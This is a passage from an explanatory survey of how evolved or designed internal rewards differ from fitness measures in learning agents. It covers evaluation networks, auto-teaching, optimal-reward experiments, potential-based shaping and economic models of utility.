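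Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo describe each agent's objective as surviving for as long as possible, but the learning rule includes no reward for survival. The agent learns only from its own evaluations. In the version for rule-based agents, the learning rule uses only whether the evaluation rose or fell, not by how much. Suppose an agent walks in a circle, and its evaluation rises by 0.1 on each of five steps and falls by 0.5 on the sixth. The changes add up to zero, but the rule encourages five moves and discourages one.

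### Learning and evolution, together and apart

Ackley and Littman measured the average time to extinction for populations that only learned, only evolved, or did both. According to Mitchell and Forrest, populations that did both lasted longest, those that only learned lasted almost as long, and those that only evolved died out much sooner.

Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo repeated the comparison with 4,000 runs of each kind, stopping any run that reached 2,000 steps:

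| Agents | Average survival of the population, in steps |
|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 |
| Learning only | 1,015 |
| Fixed networks, no learning or evolution | 905 |
| Random walk | 864 |
| Evolution only | 837 |

Learning again beat evolution, and combining them worked best. But learning alone gave about 70% of the advantage over a random walk, even though selection could not tune the evaluator in those populations. Some untuned evaluators will favour plants by luck. On these figures, having an evaluator mattered more than evolving it.

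The runs in the rebuilt version were too short to show much about evolution. According to Out of Control's *Artificial Evolution*, successful individuals in Ackley and Littman's world lived for 25,000 steps, more than twelve times as long as an entire run in the rebuilt version.

How long populations survived also depended on the form of the networks. When Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo replaced both networks with short lists of adjustable if-then rules, populations that learned and evolved lasted 1,277 steps on average. Rule-based populations that only learned averaged 1,149 steps, longer than the neural populations that did both. A population's survival is therefore a poor measure of how good its evaluator is, because a better learner can make better use of the same signal.

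### Which genes selection conserved

Ackley and Littman looked for more direct evidence in the genes. A gene that matters for survival stays much the same across the population because agents with a damaged copy leave fewer offspring, while mutations accumulate in genes that don't matter. Ackley and Littman compared the genes that made the evaluation network favour nearby food with the genes that gave the action network its initial tendency to approach food.

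In early generations, the evaluation genes stayed fairly constant while the action genes varied. Agents had to learn to approach food, so they needed an evaluator that favoured it. Later the pattern reversed, as agents were born approaching food and the evaluation genes began to vary. Ackley and Littman interpreted this as a Baldwin effect. *Learning and evolution* describes a disadvantage of learning that would push a population this way. A learner behaves badly until it has learned, so it accumulates less fitness than an agent born with the same skill. Mitchell and Forrest caution that nobody had fully analysed the effect or measured its strength.

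The late phase allows what Ackley and Littman call shielding, in which a good inherited action network protects a bad evaluator from selection. Suppose agents are born with an instinct to approach plants, and a mutation gives one of them an evaluator that rates plants as bad. Each time that agent approaches a plant, learning slightly weakens the instinct. If the instinct fades slowly, the agent still eats well and breeds, and its offspring inherit both the good instinct and the bad evaluator. Selection removes the evaluator only if learning weakens the instinct early enough to reduce the agent's number of offspring.

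Because of shielding, an evolved population can behave well even if its internal reward is unsound. The evaluator may also be left over from an earlier period when agents still had to learn, so a researcher cannot assume it reflects what selection favours now. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo associate both effects with runs of more than three million steps, so their own runs could not test either.

### Networks that set their own targets

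An agent can learn from an evaluation only whether its last move helped, so it has to find better moves by trial and error. It can improve more directly if it has a target, which is the output it should have produced. In ordinary supervised learning, a human trainer supplies the targets.

The environment can supply some targets too. *Learning and evolution* describes a 1994 experiment in which Nolfi and colleagues selected simulated animals for finding food but trained them to predict what they would sense after each move. The animals moved on a grid and sensed the angle and distance of the nearest piece of food. After each move, the program compared the animal's prediction with the actual reading and adjusted the connections in its neural network to reduce the error. In each generation, the 20 animals out of 100 that ate most had five offspring each, which inherited their parents' original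 connections but not the changes made by learning.

The populations that learned to predict evolved to find food faster and reached higher fitness than populations that didn't learn. Other experiments had similar results even when the learning task had no clear connection to the task under selection. A training signal can therefore raise fitness without measuring it, as long as evolution can select starting connections that the training will improve.

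Nolfi and Parisi (1993), in *Auto-teaching*, let the genotype supply the targets. Their network has two sets of outputs. The motor outputs move the agent, and the teaching outputs, computed from the same sensor readings, serve as targets for the motor outputs. The agent inherits the connections for both. Those leading to the teaching outputs stay fixed, and those leading to the motor outputs change at every step. In its simplest form, the change in a connection is

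Δw = η(t − o)x

where t is the teaching output, o is the motor output, x is the input on that connection and η is the learning rate. If the motor output is 0.2, the teaching output is 0.9, the input is 1 and the learning rate is 0.1, the connection grows by 0.07.

The teaching outputs depend on what the agent senses and contain no information about success. The agent moves its behaviour towards them whether or not it has just eaten. The fitness measure affects them only through selection, which keeps the genotypes whose teaching outputs produced good behaviour over a whole life. Nolfi and Parisi concluded that the networks had evolved an ability to learn to behave well, rather than to behave well from birth.

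Learning of this kind is useful when conditions change between generations. In a later experiment based on the Khepera robot, Nolfi and Parisi had the robot search for a target it could not sense, and they alternated dark and light walls from one generation to the next. Infrared sensors detect light walls from further away than dark ones, so the best response to a given reading depends on the shade of the walls. Self-teaching robots could adjust to the walls they found and did better than robots that did not learn.

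### Why the best target for an output is not that output

Nolfi and Parisi call a neural network "ecological" if its outputs affect its later inputs. In their 1994 paper, *Desired Answers Do Not Correspond to Good Teaching Inputs in Ecological Neural Networks*, they reported that the best way to teach such a network to produce an output X is usually to give it a target other than X.

A robot's moves determine what it senses next, and so what it gets to practise. This makes its network ecological, unlike one that learns to recognise handwritten digits, whose answer to one picture has no effect on which picture comes next. The digit network's trainer can also show it each digit as often as necessary.

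A simplified example shows why this matters. A robot should produce a turning output of 0.5 near a wall and 0 on open floor, and some of its connections serve both situations. Each step near a wall moves the wall output 10% of the way towards the target t. Each step on open floor, where the robot is learning to drive straight, drags the wall output 1% of the way towards 0. A robot that turns at 0.5 gets clear quickly and spends only one step in ten near a wall. Its output stays at 0.5 if the two effects balance:

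0.1 × 0.1 × (t − 0.5) = 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.5

The solution is t = 0.95. With a target of 0.5, the output would settle below 0.5 and the robot would turn too weakly.

The right target also depends on the robot's own behaviour. A robot that spent half its steps near walls would need a target of only 0.55, because it would get more practice at turning. An engineer who used the correct move for each situation as the target would miss this. Evolution can find the 0.95 target because it selects on the robot's resulting behaviour, without comparing the teaching outputs with correct moves.

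An observer would conclude from this robot's teaching output that it was aiming for nearly the sharpest possible turn, but it turns at half strength and does well. A gap between an evolved signal and good behaviour may therefore be part of how the signal works. However, the balance between the two holds only under the conditions in which it evolved, including the robot's lifespan.

### Motivation without clues about the body

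Batali and Grundy point out that the inputs to Ackley and Littman's evaluation network included the agent's own health and energy, the quantities that determined which agents died and which reproduced. An evaluator that simply added those two inputs would already be useful. They wanted to know whether evolution could build what they call a motivation system from inputs that were harder to interpret.

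They replaced the usual grid of food and predators with an abstract world of 16 numbered states. The agent's network receives the state's number as four binary digits, with nothing to indicate which digits matter for fitness or which describe the agent's own body. The agent has four actions. One function determines which state follows each action, and another determines how much fitness each state adds or subtracts. They used three such worlds:

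- In count-flip, each action flips one of the four digits. A state with two 1s adds 1 to fitness, a state with three or four 1s subtracts 1, and the others add nothing.
- In mod-inc, the actions add 0, 1, 2 or 3 to the state's number, which wraps around after 15. The fitness added is the remainder after dividing the number by 3, minus 1.
- In small-world, the state moves forward by one to three places, depending on both the action and the current state. Numbers divisible by 4 add 1, numbers that leave a remainder of 1 subtract 1, and the others add nothing.

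Batali and Grundy measured the difficulty of each world by how unpredictable its functions are. A world's fitness function is difficult if similar states have different fitness values. In mod-inc, for example, states 4 and 5 differ in only one binary digit, but state 4 adds nothing to fitness and state 5 adds 1. They also measured how much it matters to choose the right action in each state. This matters much more in mod-inc than in count-flip, though the two worlds are otherwise about equally difficult.

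Batali and Grundy's agents followed Ackley and Littman's two-network plan. In some worlds, learning agents outperformed agents whose behaviour was entirely innate, and the learners' behaviour became more innate over the generations. In other simulations, neither happened. The outcome depended heavily on the world and the agent's design, which is a reason not to generalise from any single grid world.

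Where motivation systems did evolve, they estimated the fitness consequences of actions fairly accurately. Some distortions in these estimates improved behaviour by exploiting regularities in the world, making its important features easier to learn, or building a strategy into the evaluation.

Count-flip can show how a distortion helps if it is combined with a learning rule that uses only the sign of the change in evaluation. (This combination is hypothetical, and Batali and Grundy's distortions may have worked differently.) Every action flips a digit, so an agent in a state with two 1s cannot stay there. Its best plan is to move to a state with one 1 and then back, which earns 1 point every other step. If the evaluator copies the fitness function exactly, the good move from a state with two 1s lowers the evaluation from 1 to 0, and the bad move lowers it to −1. Both changes are negative,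 so the agent cannot learn which move is better.

Suppose the evaluator gives the same high rating to states with one 1 and states with two 1s, and a low rating to all others. Moving between the highly rated states produces no signal, and leaving them produces a negative one, so the agent learns to stay on the best cycle. The agent learns better because the evaluator misrates the fitness of the four states with a single 1.

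### Evolved reward terms and learning settings

It is hard to tell from an evaluation network's weights what it favours. Researchers on the Cyber Rodent project, which Doya and Uchibe described in 2005, evolved parts of the learning process that are easier to interpret. The Cyber Rodents are small wheeled robots with cameras. They recharge by finding battery packs and "mate" by exchanging genotypes over an infrared link, so they have to manage both survival and reproduction.

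In a 2008 paper, *Co-evolution of Shaping Rewards and Meta-parameters in Reinforcement Learning*, Elfwing, Uchibe, Doya and colleagues kept a written task reward and evolved an addition to it, called a shaping reward. The genotype defines a potential Φ, which is a number for each state. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the task reward plus

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. If Φ is higher near a battery, the agent gets a positive signal for approaching one, long before it reaches it. They tested the method on a simulated car that has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, and transferred evolved settings from simulation to a real foraging robot.

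A shaping reward of this form cannot make a bad policy the best one. Ng, Harada and Russell proved this in 1999, and the staring forager shows why. Give that robot a potential of 1 when food is in view and 0 otherwise, with γ at 0.99. It receives 0.99 when food comes into view, −0.01 for each further step of looking at it, and −1 when it loses sight of it. If it stares at the glass case for ever, the discounted total is

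0.99 − 0.01 × (0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + …) = 0.99 − 0.99 = 0

The original reward of 0.1 per step made staring worth 10. With the shaping reward, staring earns nothing overall, and a task reward for eating would draw the robot away from it. A badly evolved potential can still make learning slow, and in a short life slow learning can reduce fitness as much as a wrong goal.

The genotype also set the learning rate, the discount factor (γ) and the temperature, which controls how often the agent tries actions it currently rates lower. Two agents with identical rewards can behave quite differently if these settings differ. With γ at 0.99, a battery 50 steps away keeps about 61% of its value. With γ at 0.9, it keeps about 0.5%, so the agent will hardly be drawn to it. If the agent rates two actions at 1 and 0.5, it picks the higher-rated one about 99% of the time at a temperature of 0.1 and about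 62% of the time at a temperature of 1.

A 2011 paper by the same group, *Darwinian Embodied Evolution of the Learning Ability for Survival*, removed the central scoring program. Each of a few robots hosted a population of virtual agents that took turns controlling its body. An agent could reproduce only by exchanging genotypes with another robot, and its chance of leaving offspring depended on its energy level at that moment. The genotype set the agent's reward functions, its learning settings and the rule for choosing between basic behaviours. The agent learned the behaviours themselves during its life. The group compared this scheme with ordinary centralised selection in simulation, then tried the evolved solutions on two real robots.

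Kanagawa and Doya's prey and predators also evolve their rewards, but their whole reward consists of a few numbers. In all of these designs, the reward stays fixed during an agent's life. Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, instead lets agents' reward functions change while they learn, arguing that a fixed reward limits how far an agent can adapt. This could let an agent abandon a harmful reward without waiting for selection, but it also gives the reward another way to diverge from fitness.

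### An internal estimate of fitness

The designs described so far all use the signal to push behaviour in a particular direction. *How the Symbol Grounding of Living Organisms Can Be Realized* (van Hateren, 2015) proposes a signal that controls only how much an agent changes. An organism's true fitness is its expected rate of reproduction at a given moment, which falls when food is scarce and reaches zero at death. On this theory, organisms also carry a rough internal estimate of that rate. They make small random changes to their behaviour, or to what they pass to their offspring, when the estimate is high and large ones when it is low.

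If the typical size of a change is 1 divided by the estimate, an agent with an estimate of 4 makes changes of about 0.25 and an agent with an estimate of 0.5 makes changes of about 2. Most large random changes are harmful, but an agent in serious trouble has little to lose. If a change makes it much better off, its estimate rises and its later changes become smaller. Van Hateren argues that the method is beneficial on average because the few lineages that succeed can then grow exponentially, and reports that it works in evolutionary simulations. The method applies only where an agent cannot foresee the effect of a change. Where genes or memory already indicate what to do, the agent should do that instead.

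Van Hateren takes the estimate to be spread through the organism's physiology, not held in a separate network that a researcher could read out. The estimate may omit something that affects fitness, or include it but measure it badly or give it the wrong weight. It may also include something irrelevant, perhaps because the organism cannot easily separate it from something that matters. Selection favours better estimates but requires only that they be good enough. A factor that is an error today may also become useful if the environment changes.

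In Ackley and Littman's agents, an evaluation network that overrates a place trains the agent to go there. Here, an overestimate of fitness does not draw the agent anywhere, but an agent that wanders into the overrated condition will stay because it stops varying its behaviour. An underestimate makes the agent keep abandoning behaviour that was working.

Van Hateren is doubtful about building this into machines. The mechanism depends on self-reproduction that can grow without limit, which people would probably not accept in an artificial system. It is also unclear whether a goal other than reproduction would remain stable.

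### Where a mismatch can enter

| Design | What the agent inherits | What changes during life | What the signal is computed from | Where a mismatch can enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation network | The evaluator and a starting action network | The action network | The change in evaluation since the last step | The evaluator favours the wrong things, possibly hidden by good instincts |
| Auto-teaching | Connections for motor and teaching outputs | Connections to the motor outputs | The gap between teaching and motor outputs | The targets suit only the situations and lifespan that selection tuned them for |
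| Motivation system in abstract worlds | An evaluator with no labelled clues to fitness | The network that chooses actions | The digits of the state's number | Distortions in the evaluator, some of which help |
| Shaping reward and learning settings | A potential, a learning rate, a discount factor and a temperature | Learned values and policy | The task reward plus the change in potential | The task reward is wrong, or the settings make the agent short-sighted or slow to learn |
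| Fitness estimate | A rough model of the agent's own reproduction rate | Behaviour, by random variation, and parts of the model | Conditions in the body and surroundings | The model omits, misweighs or invents a factor, so the agent varies too little or too much |

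## Why the best internal reward is usually not the fitness measure

Even a perfect search would usually find an internal reward that differs from the fitness measure. The reward has to train a particular agent with limited senses, memory and lifespan, and the fitness measure often gives such an agent too little to learn from. Evolution searches by trial and error, so a mismatch may also arise because the search stopped too soon.

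### The optimal reward equation

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, defined the best reward for a given learner as

r* = argmax over r in R of E[F(h)]

where "argmax" means the choice that makes the quantity after it as large as possible. The symbols have these meanings:

- r is a candidate reward function, which turns what the agent senses and remembers into a number at each step.
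- R is the set of candidates.
- h is the history of one life, meaning everything the agent observed and did while it learned under r.
- F(h) is the fitness of that life.
- E[…] is the average over many lives, since chance determines both the environment an agent is born into and what happens to it there.

The history depends on the learner as well as on r, so an agent with a different learning algorithm or a longer memory may have a different r*.

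If R, the set of candidate rewards, includes the fitness-based reward, the optimal reward in R can never do worse than the fitness-based one. For example, if agents with the fitness-based reward eat 200 meals on average, the best average in R must be at least 200, because the search could always return the fitness-based reward itself. This guarantee may not hold for robots. If a fitness measure counts distance walked and the robot cannot sense distance, its internal reward cannot copy that measure.

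The argument applies only to true averages over the environments in the equation. A search that tests each reward on only a few lifetimes may pick one that did well by chance, and the best reward for one set of environments may be bad in another. The argument also doesn't establish how large the advantage is, which has to be measured by experiment.

### The boxes experiment

Singh and colleagues ran their box-opening test in a world small enough for a nearly exhaustive search. The agent lives on a 6 × 6 grid, divided into four 3 × 3 rooms by barriers with gaps in them. Two of the grid's four corners each hold a box, which makes six possible environments. The boxes stay in place for an agent's whole life but may be in different corners for the next agent.

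A closed box contains food. When the agent opens it, the box is half-open for one step and then fully open. The agent can eat only during the half-open step. An open box closes again with probability 0.1 at each step. A meal adds 1 to fitness and leaves the agent full for one step, then hungry again.

The agents used Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.99. Their reward could depend on hunger and the state of the two boxes, which gives seven possible combinations, but not on the agent's location. Singh and colleagues tested 54,000 ways of assigning rewards to these combinations. They tried each one with several learning rates and exploration rates and kept its best average, so that no reward ranked low just because the learner had unsuitable settings.

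In one version of the experiment, agents lived for 10,000 steps and closed boxes always held food. In the other, agents lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first 10,000.

A fitness-based reward in this world has one value for having just eaten and a single lower value for everything else. The table compares the best of these with the best reward of any kind:

| Agent's state | Best reward, food throughout | Best fitness-based, food throughout | Best reward, food in second half only | Best fitness-based, food in second half only |
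|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Full, one box open | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one open and one closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one half-open and one open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one half-open and one closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

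Both of the best rewards favour opening a box. With food throughout, a hungry agent gets 0.1 or 0.2 when a box is half-open and a small punishment otherwise. With food only in the second half, it gets −0.01 when a box is half-open, which is still a punishment but is 0.04 better than the reward in any other hungry state. Only the differences between rewards affect which behaviour is best, because adding the same amount to every reward raises the return of all behaviours equally.

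In the long version of the experiment, the boxes are empty for the first 10,000 steps. During that time, an agent with the fitness-based reward receives −0.01 whatever it does, so it has no reason to learn the way to the boxes. An agent with the best reward learns where the boxes are and how to open them, so when the food arrives, it only has to learn to eat. Singh and colleagues found that its fitness rose at a nearly constant rate from that point, while the agent with the fitness-based reward ate slowly at first and sped up as it learned.

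The best reward also taught agents to use both boxes. An open box takes 10 steps on average to close, and a good route from one box to the other takes fewer than 10, so an agent usually does better by walking to the other box than by waiting. Agents with the fitness-based reward mostly waited beside one box. The best rewards in the table are higher for eating while the other box is still open, which tends to happen when the agent has recently come from there.

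### Why mild punishment for hunger helps

The best fitness-based rewards punish hunger slightly at every step. Although an agent in this world is hungry nearly all the time, the penalty helps because it makes the agent explore early in Q-learning. Every entry in the agent's table begins between −0.001 and 0.001. If each hungry step gives a reward of −0.01, the entry for any action the agent tries soon falls below zero. Untried actions then have the highest entries, so the agent tries them next.

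If hunger has a reward of exactly 0, the entries stay near their random starting values until the agent happens to eat. Until then, the agent explores only through its occasional random actions. Singh and colleagues found that the best reward beat every reward that gave hunger a value of exactly 0 by a large margin.

### Too much reward for a useful step

A reward for opening boxes can stop an agent from eating. Suppose an agent earns 1 for opening a box and 0.05 for a meal, and the next box is always ten steps away. Its future openings have a total discounted value of about 9.5. Stopping to eat delays them all by one step, which reduces their value by 1%, or about 0.095. The meal is worth only 0.05, so the agent learns to walk on without eating. If the meal were worth 0.2, it would stop to eat.

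In another experiment on the same grid, Singh and colleagues measured how precise this balance has to be. One corner had food and another had water. Only eating raised fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat, and an agent that had drunk became thirsty again with a probability of 0.1 per step. The researchers tested 3,240 rewards over lives of 75,000 steps.

Every reward that beat the best fitness-based one included a penalty for thirst. The best penalty for being thirsty while hungry was 0.04, and only penalties close to that gave any advantage. With some of the other rewards, agents spent much less time thirsty but did not eat often enough.

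A standard textbook rule in reinforcement learning is to reward what the agent should achieve, not how it should achieve it. Singh and colleagues still consider this good advice for people who write rewards by hand. They found their own rewards for useful steps by testing thousands of candidates, and a designer guessing at a thirst penalty would probably miss the narrow range that works.

### A reward for variety

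In the worm-foraging experiment, the agent with the fitness-based reward got stuck, even though it planned much more thoroughly than the Q-learners in the boxes world. After every step, it updated a model of the world and computed the best policy for that model. It got stuck because its model was built on the assumption that the current observation contained all the relevant information. The model did not track which corridors the agent had just found empty, and it kept predicting worms where the agent had once found one.

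The best reward was

0.147 × (1 if the agent has just eaten, otherwise 0) + 0.989 × (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same state. Repeating an action immediately makes c equal to 1, so the second part is zero. After 2 steps the bracket is 0.5, and after 20 steps it is 0.95. The agent therefore did best by working through the corridors systematically and coming back to each one after a while.

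Most exploration bonuses shrink as the agent becomes familiar with its surroundings, but this one recovers for any place the agent stays away from. That is useful here because each new worm appears at the end of a different corridor from the last. The reward kept the agent moving even though the agent's model was still as wrong as before.

### What the agent lacks

A fitness-based reward can be bad to learn from for several reasons, one of which is sparse feedback. In the boxes world, an agent's fitness doesn't change until it finds a box, opens it and immediately eats the food. A reward for opening boxes gives the agent something to learn from before it eats.

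A short life is a separate problem, because an agent needs time to learn even from frequent feedback. Singh and colleagues point out that their Q-learners would eventually reach the fitness-maximising policy with a simple fitness-based reward if the boxes world never changed, but their lives were too short for that. Even in a long life, the meals an agent misses while learning lower its total.

More time would not help an agent that cannot plan far enough ahead. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested this in the worm world with agents that could see the worm from anywhere. They varied how many steps ahead the agent planned and searched for the best reward at each depth:

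- At depth 0 the agent did not plan at all and moved at random, so no reward made any difference.
- At depths from 1 to 7 the agent sometimes could not foresee reaching the worm. A reward for variety helped greatly, and in some cases it was worth at least two extra steps of planning.
- At depth 8 or more the agent could always plan a route to the worm. The fitness-based reward was then optimal.

The experiment by Sorg and colleagues is the cleanest evidence that a different reward makes up for an agent's limits, because they changed only the planning depth and the reward. It also shows that the benefit is greatest for agents of intermediate ability, since very weak learners cannot use a good reward and very strong ones do not need it.

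Poor memory or perception can do similar damage to an agent that plans perfectly. When Sorg and colleagues hid the distant worms again, agents rewarded for variety ate about 65% as much as an agent that remembered which corridors it had checked. In another test, a dark room in the middle of the grid covered two squares that the agent could not tell apart. Agents with the fitness-based reward kept going in and out on the same side, because their model predicted that they would sometimes come out on the other. Agents with the best reward, which penalized entering places their model predicted badly, took the long way round and ate over six times as much.

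Sorg and colleagues then replaced the dark room with a fan that blew agents away from the food. In this new environment, the reward they had tuned for the dark room worked nearly as well as one tuned for the fan, and more than twice as well as the fitness-based reward. Avoiding what they predicted badly helped agents in both environments.

The best internal reward can also differ from the fitness measure because it can pass on knowledge about what all the environments have in common. In the boxes world, food always comes from boxes, but the boxes' location varies from one agent to the next. Singh and colleagues argue that the reward should encode the link between boxes and food and leave each agent to learn where the boxes are. An inherited preference for opening boxes is useful in all six environments, but an inherited route to them would be wrong in most.

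Changing the reward can also help more than improving the learner. Sorg and colleagues tested this on the acrobot, a standard task in which an agent swings a two-jointed arm until its tip rises above a line. The designer's score depends only on the time taken. Adding a reward for the height of the tip helped at every resolution of the agent's value estimates except the coarsest. From many starting points, it helped more than choosing a better resolution.

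### A learner without limits

If a different reward works by making up for an agent's limits, its advantage should disappear when those limits do, and Sorg and colleagues conjecture that it does. An unbounded agent with the fitness-based reward would already maximize expected fitness, so no other reward could improve on it.

An agent is "unbounded" in this sense only if it has a fast computer, knows how likely each possible environment is, explores in the way that best balances learning against eating, and maximises the same total that the fitness measure counts. An agent that discounts future meals can lose fitness even if it plans perfectly. The worm world met these conditions closely enough at depth 8 because it had only nine squares and the agent could see all of them.

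The conjecture also does not imply that evolution would give an unbounded agent a copy of the fitness measure. Many rewards would lead such an agent to the same best behaviour, so selection would not favour one of them over another. But an inherited reward that compensated for an ancestor's limits could harm descendants that no longer have those limits. For example, if a lineage that had needed a reward for variety evolved better eyes and memory, its members might keep wandering instead of going straight to food until selection changed the reward.

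### Differences that leave the best behaviour unchanged

Potential-based shaping, the method behind the evolved rewards for the Cyber Rodents, adds the change in potential, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), to the reward for each move. To see why this leaves the best policy unchanged, add up the extra rewards along any path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, discounting each as usual:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

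The +γΦ(s₁) in one bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the next, and later terms cancel the same way. Only the potential of the starting state remains, which the agent cannot change. This shifts every policy's total reward by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change.

Other extra rewards can change the order. Suppose an agent learning to cycle to a goal earns 0.1 for every metre it gets closer and loses nothing for moving away. It can ride in circles and earn the bonus on half of every lap. Researchers had this problem with a simulated bicycle in 1998. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced several well-known failures of this sort to extra rewards that did not come from a potential. They also proved that rescaling the reward and adding rewards that come from a potential are the only changes that are safe without further assumptions about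 the environment.

Shaping can still affect how fast an agent learns. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a Q-learner with a shaping reward learns exactly as it would without one if its table started with Φ(s) added to every entry for state s. Take a step from a state with a potential of 2 to one with a potential of 3, with γ at 0.99 and a task reward of r. With shaping and a table of zeros, the error that drives learning is

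r + (0.99 × 3 − 2) + 0.99 × 0 − 0 = r + 0.97

Without shaping, but with 2 and 3 already in the table, it is

r + 0.99 × 3 − 2 = r + 0.97

The two learners make the same corrections and choose actions the same way under all the usual selection rules. An evolved potential therefore amounts to inherited initial value estimates, which experience gradually replaces.

The result also explains the punishment for hunger in the boxes world. A potential of 1 in every state adds a reward of 0.99 × 1 − 1 = −0.01 at each step, which equals the best fitness-based reward's punishment for hunger in the version where food came late. Giving an agent a reward of 0.5 for a meal and −0.01 otherwise is therefore the same as giving it 0.51 for a meal and 0 otherwise, with every entry in its table starting 1 higher. That increase is about twice the reward for a meal, so the agent starts with a very optimistic estimate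 of everything it has not tried.

The effect of shaping wears off, so it cannot do everything that the best rewards did. Singh and colleagues note that a shaping reward for opening boxes would be useful in the longer version only if its effect lasted through 10,000 steps without food. Shaping would also fail in the worm world, where the agent's best policy under its faulty model was to stay stuck. That agent needed a reward that made its planning produce a different policy throughout its life.

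### The same question in economics

Economists, who call the internal score utility, have asked why people value food and sex for their own sake even though evolution selects only for leaving descendants. Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, answers that people who judged their choices by the number of children that followed would often draw the wrong conclusion, because the sample would be very small. An inherited taste for certain foods is instead based on the experience of a great many ancestors.

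Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, give a worked example. Option A produces two offspring with a probability of 2/3 and one otherwise. Option B produces two with a probability of 1/3 and one otherwise. An individual that tries each option once, picks the one that produced more and tosses a coin if they tie will settle on B one time in three. An individual born with a preference for A always chooses it and has 1.67 offspring on average, while the experimenter averages 1.56 after settling. If those averages held for ten generations, the individual born preferring A would have about twice as many descendants as the experimenter.

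Robson compares utility with the scoring system in the chess program Deep Blue. Deep Blue could not look ahead to the end of the game, so it scored the pieces and positions it would have after a few moves. Pieces matter only because they help the program win, just as food matters in evolution only because it helps an animal produce offspring. Sorg and colleagues' agents had the same difficulty, because they could not plan far enough ahead to reach the worm.

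An animal that meets 100 foods in pairs would need only 100 inherited utilities, one for each food. If evolution had instead fixed the choices themselves, the animal would need 4,950 of them, one for each pair. A companion paper, *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (Robson, 2001), shows that a suitable utility function also lets individuals adapt quickly to gambles whose odds they do not know, using a simple rule that requires no beliefs about probability.

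Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, model the case where an agent understands that its actions have consequences but misjudges them. The agent can take a meal or refuse it. It survives to reproduce with probability p if it eats and q if it does not. It cannot observe p and q directly, so it uses unreliable signals to form an estimate, δ, of the difference p − q. Surviving has a utility of 1, and evolution can attach a further utility y to the act of eating. The agent eats if y + δ is above zero. The best y satisfies

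E[p − q, given that δ = −y] = 0

The agent should be undecided between eating and refusing exactly when the two are equally good on average. If the agent interprets its signals correctly, the best y is zero and a utility for survival alone is enough.

In one of their examples, p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the agent observes it perfectly. The true q is always 1/3, but the agent's signal about q is pure noise, also spread evenly from 0 to 1. When the two options look equal to the agent, eating is actually better by 1/6 on average. The agent survives 50% of the time with no utility for eating, and about 52.5% of the time with the best utility, y = 1/3. An agent that knew both probabilities would survive 55.6% of the time. The added utility corrects more of the agent's mistakes than it causes.

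The best utility for an action therefore depends on how badly the agent misjudges the action, counting only the cases where the agent is nearly undecided. An action can be vital to reproduction yet need no utility of its own. If an animal enjoys sex and knows that courtship leads to sex, it does not also need to enjoy courtship. The agents in the boxes world needed a reward for opening boxes because they did not know at birth that boxes led to food.

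Utility may even depend on things that have no effect on survival. Samuelson and Swinkels consider a hunter who judges the dangers of a hunt fairly well but badly underestimates the risk of famine. The hunter's judgement is therefore reliable about whether to go hunting but not about whether to eat a steak that is already there. Evolution can handle both cases by making it unpleasant to leave a visible steak uneaten. Utility then depends on cues such as the steak's smell, which indicates which judgement the hunter is using but does not change the steak's food value.

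These models show what would be advantageous, but not how human tastes arose. Vromen (2003), in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, objects that Robson overlooks relevant ideas from other evolutionary theories, and that including them leads to a somewhat different picture of human behaviour. Samuelson and Swinkels do at least address whether evolution could find the best utility. In their model, fitness has a single peak as how much an agent likes something varies, so small mutations in that liking are enough to reach it.

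### From exhaustive search to learned rewards

Testing every candidate reward works only for tiny worlds. Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the exhaustive search in the food-and-water world with genetic programming, which evolved short programs that computed a reward from the agent's state. The evolved rewards beat the best one from the exhaustive search, partly because they could use any number, not just those on a preset list. When Niekum added up to four irrelevant random inputs, evolution slowed only a little and the programs evolved to ignore them.

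Another approach calculates which way to adjust the reward. Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, did this while the agent was running, for agents that choose actions by planning. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, extended it to agents that learn a policy directly. Their method repeats these steps:

1. The agent plays and adjusts its policy to increase the sum of the task reward and a learned internal reward.
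2. The program estimates how the adjusted policy changes the task reward alone.
3. It works backwards through the policy adjustment to find how each number in the internal reward contributed to that change.
4. It alters those numbers in the direction that increases the task reward.

Zheng and colleagues tested this method on 15 Atari video games and on simulated robot bodies, and it improved performance on most of them. The internal reward and the policy developed together in a single life, so the results don't show whether the reward would be useful to a newborn agent.

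In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020) returned to separate lifetimes. Each agent starts with a random policy and learns only from the internal reward, which is all that passes from one life to the next. A neural network computes that reward from the agent's entire history. In one test, agents had 200 attempts to find an invisible goal that stayed in one place within a life but moved between lives. A useful reward has to make the agent explore places it has not visited until it finds the goal, then go straight back there. A reward that depends only on the current state cannot do both.

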